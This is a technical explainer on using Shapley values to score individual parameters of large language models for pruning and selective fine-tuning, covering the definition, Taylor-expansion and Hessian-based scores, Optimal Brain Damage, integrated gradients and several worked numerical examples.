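# Shapley values for individual parameters in large language models: approximation, Fisher information, pruning and targeted fine-tuning

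## What it means to score a single parameter with a Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among its participants, or "players". Each player gets its average contribution over every order in which the players could have joined. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953). Machine learning researchers later used it to assign credit within their own systems, and *Model Shapley* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to individual parameters, the learned numbers in a large language model. Each of the model's billions of parameters is a player, and its score estimates how much it contributes to the model's performance, both alone and together with the others.

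### Weights, loss, and two reasons to rank weights

A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. Its parameters, or weights, are the entries of those matrices, and training sets their values. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Google's PaLM has 540 billion, according to *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025).

Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. It is the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of this loss, which is also better when lower.

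Two common tasks require ranking a model's weights. The first is pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller or reduce the computation needed to run it. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, from structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. The second is fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on data for a narrower task, such as writing code. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (Chen, Yang and Wu, 2026) studies a version in which at most *k* weights may change. Both tasks need a score to rank the weights and choose a parameter mask, the list of weights that are kept or may change.

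The importance of one part of a model depends on which other parts are still there, so scoring a part by the damage from removing it alone can be misleading. Ding and colleagues found this when they removed whole layers. Removing layer 27 hurt their model least (perplexity 14.98), followed by layer 10 (14.99) and layer 11 (15.02). Yet the best pair to remove was 10 and 11 (15.43), not 27 and 10 (15.45). Removing one layer, re-testing and then removing the next also missed the best pair. The gap in this example is tiny, but the rankings of the middle layers changed considerably as other layers were removed. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging the effect of removing a part over all combinations of the other parts.

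### The definition, with an example

A cooperative game consists of a set of *n* players and a function *v* that gives a payoff for every coalition, meaning every subset of the players. The empty coalition has payoff zero. Now line the players up in some order and let them join one at a time. Each one changes the payoff when it joins, and that change is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value of player *i* is the average of its marginal contribution over all *n*! orders:

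$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players before *i* in the order $\pi$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a game with three players. Alone, the players earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Three players can join in six orders:

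| Order of joining | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 adds | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 32/6 ≈ 5.33 |
| Player 2 adds | 11 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 50/6 ≈ 8.33 |
| Player 3 adds | 7 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 68/6 ≈ 11.33 |

In the order 2, 3, 1, for instance, player 2 arrives first and brings 11, player 3 raises the total from 11 to 23, and player 1 raises it from 23 to 25. The three averages add up to 25, the payoff of the full team. Simpler scores don't add up to this payoff. The solo payoffs add up to 32, and the losses from removing each player in turn from the full team are 2, 4 and 7, which add up to 13.

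Player 1 brings the same 2 in two of the six orders, because in both it joins after players 2 and 3, and the order of those two makes no difference to it. Collecting such repeats gives the subset form of the same value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

*N* is the full set of players and |*S*| is the number of players in the coalition *S*. In *The Shapley Value*, Narahari (2012) interprets the fraction as the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before player *i* in a random order. For player 1, the coalitions {}, {2}, {3} and {2, 3} have weights 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6. The weighted sum is (2·7 + 1·7 + 1·7 + 2·2)/6 = 32/6, as before.

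### Why this average and no other

Many ways of averaging are possible, and the case for Shapley's rests on a uniqueness proof. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The Shapley value*, give the modern list of four properties that no other rule satisfies together:

- **Efficiency.** The values of all players add up to the payoff of the full set.
- **Symmetry.** Two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
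- **Null player.** A player that never changes any payoff gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two separate games.

Shapley's own paper needed three axioms. In Narahari's account, one of them (the "carrier" axiom) covers both efficiency and the null player.

For weights, additivity is the most useful property in practice. A loss summed over many texts is a sum of payoffs, so a weight's score on the whole collection is the sum of its scores on the parts and can be accumulated batch by batch. The 1953 paper also assumes that players measure their gains on a common scale and can transfer them. That assumption adds no restriction here, because all the weights share one payoff, the model's loss.

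It is debatable whether the average suits pruning. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* reports that the Shapley value systematically overweights redundant parameters because of its averaging, and proposes measuring how fast a parameter's marginal contribution decays as others join it. One of Shapley's market examples from 1967 illustrates the effect. One trader owns a right glove, two traders own a left glove each, and a pair sells for $1. The Shapley values are 0.667 for the right glove and 0.167 for each left one. Both left gloves have a positive score, even though a pruner could delete either one and still have a pair to sell. But if both scored zero, a pruner might delete both and have no pair left. Any ranking by a fixed list of scores has this problem with duplicates, and the Shapley value at least errs on the side of keeping them.

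### From features and layers to single weights

Most uses of the Shapley value in machine learning have far fewer players than a model has weights. In *llmSHAP (2025)*, the players are the features of the input, and the value measures how much each one contributed to an output. In data valuation, the players are the training examples, and each coalition means retraining the model on a different subset of the data, according to *Fast-DataShapley (2025)*. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and found that removing the 30 with the highest values effectively destroyed its accuracy. Ding and colleagues score whole layers.

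Scoring single weights is useful because some methods need more detail than a layer's score provides. An engineer can use a layer's score to decide how heavily to prune that layer, but not to choose which of its millions of weights to zero. Unstructured pruning and selective fine-tuning both require choosing individual weights. Individual weights can also have a very large effect on the model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few weights in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024.

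That result has two caveats. In five other models, the same team zeroed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance. The weights that matter most when removed were also bad ones to train. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo, training only the 4,096 largest weights lowered accuracy on a four-choice test from about 61% to 26%, which is close to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the matrices that contain most of the large ones instead raised accuracy to 64%. An importance score is therefore meaningful only for a stated purpose, which the payoff function specifies in a cooperative game.

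### The cost of exact values

With *n* players there are 2^*n* coalitions, and the definition requires the payoff of every one. The twelve attention heads in one layer of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, already form 4,096 coalitions (*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy*, 2026). In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a GPU's energy use among requests served together. They calculate that covering every coalition would take 255 separate runs for 8 requests and 4.3 billion for 32. For a model with seven billion weights, the number of coalitions has about 2.1 billion digits.

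The usual remedy is sampling, which means averaging the marginal contributions over some random orders and accepting a margin of error. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe several refinements. But even one order requires adding the players one at a time and measuring the payoff after each, which takes one forward pass (one run of the model over some text) per weight. Luo and colleagues timed such passes for a seven-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's H100 chip. A pass that generates one token per request took 6.7 milliseconds, and one that also read a 7,142-token prompt took 158 milliseconds. Seven billion passes would take about a year and a half at the first speed and 35 years at the second. A thousand chips would cut the 35 years to 13 days for one order, but a usable average needs many orders.

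Ding and colleagues reduce the computation needed to score layers by evaluating a sample of pruned models and training a small network to predict the performance of the rest. This works because a model has only a few dozen layers, whereas a predictor with one input for each of seven billion weights would be larger than the model itself.

Luo and colleagues avoid enumeration in a way that carries over better to weights. Every forward pass uses a shared amount of energy, mostly to read the model's weights from memory, plus a separate amount for each request. This structure let them derive a formula for the Shapley value, which assigns each request its own energy plus an equal share of the shared energy of every pass it joins. Scoring weights this way requires a similarly simple payoff, such as a Taylor expansion of the neural network's loss, because the loss itself is too complex.

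### Gradient, Hessian and Taylor expansion

The gradient has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes every entry in one backward sweep through the model, so gradients are practical to compute even for billions of weights.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ gives the curvature for weight *i*, meaning how fast the slope itself changes as that weight moves. The off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ gives the change in the slope for weight *i* when weight *j* moves. A second-order Taylor expansion combines the two into a prediction of the loss *L* after every weight $\theta_i$ has moved by some amount $\delta_i$:

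$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx\sum_i g_i\delta_i+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\delta_i^2+\sum_{i<j}H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$$

Suppose two weights have gradient entries 2 and −1, curvatures 4 and 2, and an off-diagonal entry of 3, and each weight moves by 0.1. Moving only the first weight would raise the loss by 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22, and moving only the second would lower it by 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. These changes add up to 0.13, but the expansion gives 0.16 for moving both. The difference of 0.03 is the interaction term, 3 × 0.1 × 0.1, which comes from the off-diagonal entry.

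Chen and colleagues use this expansion for a game in which only the chosen weights take a training step and the payoff is the fall in validation loss, the loss on held-out data. They prove that the Shapley values of the approximate game have a closed formula. *Filter-then-Weight (2026)* applies the same expansion with training examples as players, and notes that because of the Hessian, a group's value is not the sum of its members' values.

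The expansion is accurate only near the starting point. Its error shrinks with the cube of the step size, so it should work well for the small updates of fine-tuning. Zeroing a weight changes it by its full magnitude, so the prediction could be far off for a very large weight.

The other difficulty is that the Hessian of a seven-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10^19 entries, far too many to compute or store. The first step is to define the game by specifying what happens to a weight outside the coalition and what counts as payoff. The Taylor expansion then gives a formula for the score. The formula includes curvature, so the next step is to estimate it without the full Hessian. Xu and colleagues do this with Fisher information, a substitute that needs only gradients. The remaining steps are to compute the scores on a full-size model and check them against real deletions or real updates.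 Only scores that pass the check are worth using to prune or fine-tune.

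## Defining the game and deriving the score

A parameter's score depends on three choices: the text and loss used to measure performance, the value a weight takes when it is absent, and whether the payoff is the damage from removing weights or the gain from updating them.

### The text and the loss

A weight's score depends on the text used to compute it, so a ranking computed on Python code may differ greatly from one computed on French novels. The scoring text should therefore resemble whatever the model has to do afterwards, including the things it must not forget. Chen and colleagues combine the new task and the model's existing abilities in one validation loss, $L_{new}+\lambda L_{prior}$. $L_{new}$ is the loss on held-out examples of the new task, $L_{prior}$ grows as the model's predictions drift away from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ (0.8 in their experiments) sets the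 balance. By additivity, a weight's score is its score on the new task plus $\lambda$ times its score on the old abilities, so a weight that helps with code but disturbs everything else can rank near the bottom.

The loss is also only a stand-in for what an engineer wants. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla describe an early example from a network that read handwritten digits. They scored its 10,000 parameters, found several large groups that looked expendable, and removed the second-to-last layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. Researchers still score weights with the loss because it changes smoothly. Accuracy counts right answers, and a tiny change to one weight usually changes none of them, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere.

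### What "absent" means for a weight

Unlike a person on a team, a weight can't be removed from its matrix, because the multiplication needs some number in its place. Treating a weight as absent therefore means setting it to a reference value, usually called the baseline.

Zero is the obvious baseline for pruning. Le Cun and colleagues define deleting a parameter as setting it to zero and freezing it there. For fine-tuning, the natural baseline is the weight's value before training resumed, so an absent weight keeps that value.

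Other baselines suit other questions. In *Restoring without Forgetting*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the filters (small blocks of weights) in an image-restoration network that handle one kind of image damage. They trained a baseline network only to reproduce its input and compared it with a network trained to repair the damage. The difference between the two sets of weights isolates what the second network learned about repair. With a baseline of zero, the filters that carry ordinary image content would also have scored highly, because any network needs them.

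### Damage from removal or gain from an update

The removal game sets the weights in a coalition to zero, and the payoff is the resulting change in loss. A weight scores high if removing it tends to raise the loss a lot. The update game applies a training step only to the weights in the coalition, and the payoff is the fall in validation loss, so a high score identifies a weight worth training.

These two rankings can differ completely. A weight that is exactly zero has a removal score of zero, because removing it changes nothing in any coalition, but training may still move it a long way. A large weight that the model relies on has a high removal score, but its update score is close to zero if it already has the best value for the new task. The removal game suits pruning, and the update game suits choosing a parameter mask for fine-tuning. Swapping them is a mistake, because in OLMo the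 weights that did the most damage when removed were also bad ones to train.

The Shapley values would be the same if the game started with every weight at zero and restored the weights one at a time, with the fall in loss as the payoff. Reversing any order of restoring weights gives an order of removing them, and each weight changes the loss by the same amount in both directions, so the averages over all orders are identical.

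### From the Taylor expansion to the score

Let $\delta_i$ be the change that weight *i* undergoes when it joins the coalition: $-\theta_i$ in the removal game, or one training step in the update game. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss and *H* its Hessian, both taken at the starting point. The surrogate game replaces the true change in loss with the second-order expansion, restricted to the weights in the coalition *S*:

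$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}g_i\delta_i+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$$

The double sum counts each pair of distinct weights twice, as (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *i*), which cancels the factor of one half for those terms. It also includes the terms where *i* = *j*, which come from each weight's own curvature.

Now let weight *i* join a coalition *S*. Subtracting the payoff before from the payoff after leaves only the terms that involve *i*:

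$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=g_i\delta_i+\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\delta_i^2+\delta_i\sum_{j\in S}H_{ij}\delta_j$$

The first two terms are the same whenever *i* joins. The third depends on which weights joined earlier, and this is where the averaging over orders comes in. For any other weight *j*, exactly half of all orders put *j* before *i*. On average, then, weight *i* collects half of its interaction term with each other weight, and the sum over *S* becomes half the sum over everyone else. Chen and colleagues prove this step as a lemma. Adding the weight's own curvature term, which already carries a factor of one half, gives the score:

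$$\phi_i=\delta_i g_i+\frac{1}{2}\delta_i(H\delta)_i$$

Here $(H\delta)_i$ is the *i*-th entry of the product of the Hessian and the vector of all the changes. The scores add up to $\sum_i g_i\delta_i+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$, which is exactly the surrogate payoff of moving every weight.

In the earlier two-weight example, the weights individually change the loss by 0.22 and −0.09, and their interaction term is 0.03. Each weight gets half of the interaction term, so the scores are 0.235 and −0.075, which add up to the joint change of 0.16.

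Harsanyi dividends also explain the half. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* breaks a payoff into these dividends, where a group's dividend is what the group earns beyond what its smaller subgroups account for. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members, so each member of a pair gets half of the pair's dividend. That paper scores attention heads and ignores the dividends of groups of three or more to keep the computation feasible. A quadratic payoff has no such dividends, so the formula is the exact Shapley value of the surrogate game. The only error comes from replacing the true loss with a quadratic.

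When whole neurons or layers are the players in the surrogate game, each one's score is the sum of its weights' scores. Shapley values don't have this property in general. It holds here because, either way, a layer gets all of the interaction terms between its own weights and half of each term it shares with weights outside it. One set of weight scores is therefore enough to rank weights, neurons or layers.

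### The removal game and Optimal Brain Damage

Setting $\delta=-\theta$ gives the score for the removal game:

$$\phi_i=-\theta_i g_i+\frac{1}{2}\theta_i(H\theta)_i$$

The first term is the change in loss that the slope alone predicts. The second corrects that prediction for curvature, including half of the weight's interaction with every other weight. A negative score means that removing the weight should, on average, lower the loss.

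Most of this formula is more than three decades old. Le Cun and colleagues defined the "saliency" of a parameter as the change in the objective function caused by deleting it. Measuring that directly would have meant deleting each parameter in turn and re-running the network, so they used a Taylor series and simplified it with three approximations:

- The "extremal" approximation assumes that training has converged. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and $-\theta_i g_i$ disappears.
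- The "diagonal" approximation assumes that deleting several parameters costs the sum of deleting each one alone. All the off-diagonal entries of *H* disappear.
- The "quadratic" approximation drops everything beyond second order.

If the gradient is zero and the Hessian is diagonal, the second-order removal game gives weight $i$ a solo payoff of $\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\theta_i^2$. This is the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage, although that paper did not use game theory. A weight's contribution in this game does not depend on which other weights are removed, so its Shapley value equals its solo payoff.

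They used only the diagonal of the Hessian to reduce computation. The network in their main experiment had about 2,600 free parameters, and they called its full Hessian of 6.5 million terms "enormous". Computing the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing the gradient. Deleting parameters by saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual rise in error well until about 800 parameters, or 30%, were gone. With retraining after the deletions, performance on both the training and test digits stayed almost the same until about 60% were gone.

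Le Cun and colleagues attributed the divergence past 30% to the neglected off-diagonal terms and, as the deletions reached larger weights, the neglected higher-order terms. The number of neglected off-diagonal pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of deleted weights. Deleting 100 weights neglects 4,950 pairs, and deleting 800 neglects 319,600. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor called Optimal Brain Surgeon, disputed the diagonal assumption and said it was made for computational simplicity.

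The zero-gradient assumption is also doubtful for a large language model. Engineers rarely score parameters on the text that the model was trained on, and there is no reason to expect the gradient on new text to be zero. Keeping $-\theta_i g_i$ requires no extra gradient computation, because any method that estimates curvature from gradients has already computed $g_i$.

The full score has its own weakness because it averages over all removal orders. When weight *i* is removed in a random order, half of the other weights are already gone on average, so the score counts half of every interaction. Optimal Brain Damage in effect assumes that none of them are gone. Pruning 20% of a model falls between these two cases, closer to Optimal Brain Damage. Most of the models in the exact average have also lost a large random share of their weights. When Le Cun and colleagues tried random deletion, the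 results were so bad that the curve didn't fit on their chart. So it isn't obvious that the exact Shapley value of the true loss, even if it could be computed, would be a better pruning criterion than an approximation around the intact model.

### The update game

The update game is based on a method for scoring training data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids the usual retraining on many subsets by defining a separate small game for each training step. The players are the examples in that step's batch, a coalition is a subset of examples whose gradients go into the update, and the payoff is the change in loss on a validation example.

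Let *v* be the gradient of the validation loss, $g_z$ the gradient on training example *z*, *G* the sum of all the examples' gradients in the batch, and $\eta$ the learning rate. With the second-order expansion as the payoff, the examples' Shapley values have the closed form

$$\phi_z=-\eta\,v\cdot g_z+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}HG$$

The first term is the dot product of the example's gradient and the validation gradient, which measures how well they line up. The second is the example's interaction with the rest of the batch. The payoff is a change in loss, so a useful example has a negative score. Because of additivity, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over all steps.

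Wang and colleagues used this to score data while training GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public text collection. The first-order version added almost nothing to the training time, and the second-order version roughly doubled it. Although the Pile's makers had already filtered it in several ways, about 16% of its texts were harmful by this measure, and a model trained without them converged faster and performed better.

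Chen and colleagues follow this approach in DualSFT, their fine-tuning method, but they also let the weights be the players. Ideally, they would fine-tune the model to completion under every possible parameter mask and keep the best one. Since that is impossible, a single masked gradient step stands in for the whole of fine-tuning. Weight *i* moves by $\delta_i=-\eta G_i$, where *G* is now the training gradient summed over all the examples they score, and the payoff is the fall in validation loss. Putting this step into the general formula and reversing the sign gives

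$$\phi_i=\eta\,v_iG_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}G_i(HG)_i$$

The first term is positive if the training and validation gradients have the same sign for this weight, because then the step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. The second term accounts for the slope changing as the weights move.

Their Theorem 1 states that this is the weight's Shapley value in the second-order game and gives two versions that take less computation. The diagonal version keeps only each weight's own curvature, and the first-order version drops curvature. To see how the three differ, suppose the validation gradient is (2, −1), the training gradient is (3, 1), the learning rate is 0.1, and the Hessian has diagonal entries 4 and 2 and an off-diagonal entry of 3.

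| Version | Score of weight *i* | First weight | Second weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | $\eta v_iG_i$ | 0.600 | −0.100 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal | $\eta v_iG_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}H_{ii}G_i^2$ | 0.420 | −0.110 | 0.31 |
| Full Hessian | $\eta v_iG_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}G_i(HG)_i$ | 0.375 | −0.155 | 0.22 |

If the loss is quadratic, the step lowers it by 0.22, and the other two versions overestimate this decrease. The theorem guarantees only that each row is a correct set of Shapley values for its own surrogate game.

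Theorem 1 also gives Shapley values for the training examples, using the same numbers. These can be arranged in a table with a row for each training example and a column for each weight. Each entry is the part of the predicted improvement that comes from that example's gradient acting on that weight. In the full-Hessian version, the entry for example *n* and weight *i* is $\eta v_ig_{n,i}-\frac{\eta^2}{2}(HG)_ig_{n,i}$. Each column sums to the weight's Shapley value, and each row sums to the example's. DualSFT uses these sums to choose both weights and training data from one set of gradients.

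In the first-order and diagonal versions, a weight adds the same amount to every coalition, so there are no interactions between weights and nothing to average. DualSFT uses the diagonal version, so its weight scores are Shapley values, but of a game without interactions between weights. Two examples that affect the same weight still interact through that weight's curvature, even when the Hessian is diagonal.

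Chen and colleagues show that the practical score, which replaces the Hessian *H* with a diagonal matrix *D*, differs from the full score by $\frac{\eta^2}{2}G_i((H-D)G)_i$. They prove that both versions select the same *k* weights whenever the gap between the *k*-th and the next-highest score exceeds a bound that depends on $\eta^2$, the size of *H* − *D* and the length of the whole gradient. In a model with three billion weights, the scores are packed closely together, so that gap is probably tiny and the guarantee will seldom apply. The two masks may still overlap heavily, but the overlap has to be measured.

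In the general formula, $\delta$ can also be the step taken by Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which rescales each weight's gradient. *Filter-then-Weight* takes a similar approach for training examples and finds that each example still receives half of its interactions, provided that the rescaling is linear. When the players are weights, a weight's step must not depend on which other weights are in the coalition. Adam meets this condition because it treats each weight separately. Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole update when the gradient's norm is too large, violates it if the training code computes the norm after applying the mask.

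A single step is still a crude model of fine-tuning, which takes many steps. Wang and colleagues can add up the scores over a whole run because they score the examples as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues score the parameters only once, after a short warm-up, because the parameter mask has to exist before the restricted training starts.

### The same score from a path integral

The formula also comes out of a construction that has no coalitions in it. Move all the weights together along the straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta+\delta$, and credit each weight with its own part of the change in loss along the way:

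$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\delta_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial L(\theta+\alpha\delta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,d\alpha$$

This is the method of integrated gradients, which researchers mostly apply to a model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), it directly translates the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. *LCA* (2019), short for Loss Change Allocation, applied the same idea to individual weights. It followed the actual training path and used a first-order approximation to divide each step's change in training loss among the weights.

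If the loss is quadratic, the gradient at the point $\alpha$ along the line is $g+\alpha H\delta$. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is one half, so the integral gives $\delta_ig_i+\frac{1}{2}\delta_i(H\delta)_i$, which is exactly the Shapley score.

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, explain why the two agree. The Shapley value also comes from path integrals, but it averages them over *n*! paths, one for each order of the players. Each path moves one coordinate at a time from its old value to its new one. Ward and colleagues prove that this average equals the integral along the single straight path whenever the function is a sum of one-variable functions and products of two variables, as every quadratic function is.

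The agreement has a practical consequence. When the gradient changes at a constant rate along the line, its average is its value at the midpoint, so

$$\phi_i=\delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\!\left(\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right)$$

A single gradient, taken halfway along the change, therefore gives every weight's score, including all the interaction terms, without a Hessian. In the first two-weight example, the gradient at the midpoint is (2.35, −0.75), and multiplying by the moves of 0.1 gives 0.235 and −0.075, as before. This should work well for the update game, where the midpoint is half a training step away. In the removal game, the midpoint is a model with every weight halved, and there is little reason to expect the loss to be quadratic over that distance. Evaluating the gradient at more points along the line approximates the integral more accurately (Feng and colleagues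 used 50 for their filters), but the result is integrated gradients for the true loss rather than the Shapley value.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can differ once the loss has cubic terms. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives the example $x_1+x_1x_2^2$, with zero as the baseline. Integrated gradients assigns one third of the joint term $x_1x_2^2$ to the first variable and two thirds to the second. The Shapley value assigns half to each, since the term appears only when both are present. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives the general rule that integrated gradients divides a joint term in proportion to the exponents. When a joint term is the product of two variables with exponent 1, each variable gets half and the methods agree.

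Ward and colleagues prefer the straight path when it and the Shapley paths give different results. They argue that, for input features, the Shapley paths pass through combinations that never occur in real data, where the model's output means little. This argument has little force for weights in the update game, because both kinds of path stay within one small step of the model. In the removal game, neither is reliable. The Shapley paths pass through models with weights removed at random, the straight path passes through models with uniformly shrunken weights, and careful pruning produces neither kind of model.

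## How the score handles parameters that act together

Removing two weights together rarely costs exactly as much as the two separate removals add up to. In the surrogate removal game, the difference for weights *i* and *j* is the interaction term

$$I_{ij}=H_{ij}\theta_i\theta_j$$

and half of it goes into the score of each weight. A positive term means that losing both weights costs more than the two separate losses. Such weights back each other up, because either one can do part of the other's job. A negative term means that losing both costs less. The two weights may cancel each other, or each may be of little use without the other, so that losing the second adds little damage once the first has gone.

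The interaction term has the opposite sign in the update game, where the payoff is the reduction in loss. The full-Hessian formula of Chen and colleagues gives this term as $-\eta^2G_iH_{ij}G_j$. In the earlier example with a training gradient of (3, 1), it equals −0.09, the difference between the full-Hessian total of 0.22 and the diagonal total of 0.31.

### A three-weight example

Take a model with three weights and the loss

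$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2-t)^2+0.2(\theta_3-1)^2$$

The sum of the first two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, should equal the target *t*. The third weight acts separately and already has its best value, 1. In the first case, *t* = 2 and both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are 1. In the second, *t* = 0, $\theta_1$ = 1 and $\theta_2$ = −1. The sum equals *t* in both cases, so the loss and the gradient are zero. The table gives the increase in loss from removing each possible set of weights.

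| Weights removed | Cost when *t* = 2 | Cost when *t* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\theta_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\theta_3$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All three | 2.2 | 0.2 |

This loss is exactly quadratic, so the formula gives its exact Shapley values. When *t* = 2, the interaction term between the first two weights is +1. Each of them scores 0.5 for its own removal plus half the interaction, or 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. When *t* = 0, the interaction term is −1 and each scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The third weight scores 0.2 in both cases.

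The score of zero for $\theta_1$ is an average over removal orders. In half of them, $\theta_1$ is removed before $\theta_2$ and the loss rises by 0.5. In the other half, it is removed after $\theta_2$ and the loss falls by 0.5. $\theta_1$ therefore scores below $\theta_3$, even though deleting $\theta_1$ alone does two and a half times as much harm as deleting $\theta_3$ alone. An engineer who uses the scores to choose a single weight to delete would choose the wrong one.

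### What a diagonal approximation throws away

A diagonal approximation sets every $I_{ij}$ to zero. The score of a weight is then its solo effect, $-\theta_ig_i+\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\theta_i^2$, which in the example is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 for either value of *t*. The diagonal scores are therefore the same whether removing a pair of weights together raises the loss by 2 or leaves it unchanged.

When the score leaves out interactions between parameters, the Shapley value, a leave-one-out test and any other weighted average of marginal contributions all give the same number, so choosing among them doesn't change which parameters end up in the mask.

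DualSFT's diagonal masks don't account for cooperation between weights, so if they beat those of older methods, the reason must be something else, such as a validation gradient that reflects the model's existing abilities. Xu and colleagues keep some interactions, but only between weights in the same block, because they use blockwise Fisher information.

### No single ranking is right at every budget

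In the *t* = 0 case, the best single weight to delete is $\theta_3$, and deleting it does 0.2 of damage. The best pair to delete is $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and deleting both does none. No fixed ranking can get both right, whatever score it comes from, because the first weight it deletes is always in the pair it deletes. The Shapley ranking is right for two deletions and the solo ranking is right for one. Deleting one weight at a time and re-scoring in between also misses the best pair, because this removes $\theta_3$ first and then one of the others, for total damage of 0.7.

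In the layer-pruning experiment, too, the cheapest pair to remove did not contain the cheapest single layer.

Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, work through a small example that turns out to make the same point. Their players are three neurons in one layer, and the payoff is the network's accuracy with only the coalition's neurons in place:

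| Neurons kept | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 65% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

The example is meant as a criticism of leave-one-out pruning, which ranks each neuron by the damage from removing it alone. Neurons 1 and 2 do the least damage (5 and 10 points), but deleting both leaves only neuron 3 and an accuracy of 45%, the worst of the three possible outcomes. The criticism is fair, but the Shapley values are 25, 25 and 30 points, so the Shapley ranking also keeps neuron 3 and ends up at 45%. Neuron 1 is the best single neuron to delete, but the best pair to delete is neurons 2 and 3, which leaves neuron 1 and an accuracy of 55%.

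It is possible to repair the score for a known budget, at least on average. Suppose that a pruner will delete *k* of the *n* weights, and that weight *i* joins a random set of *k* − 1 others. Any other weight is in that set with probability (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so in the quadratic game the expected cost of removing weight *i* is

$$\phi_i^{(k)}=-\theta_ig_i+\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\theta_i^2+\frac{k-1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}I_{ij}$$

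With a budget of one weight, the last term is zero, leaving only the solo effect. Averaging over every *k* from 1 to *n* turns the fraction into one half, which gives the Shapley value. In the *t* = 0 case, the budget-specific score of $\theta_1$ is 0.5 for one deletion and 0 for two, so selecting by this score gives the best set both times.

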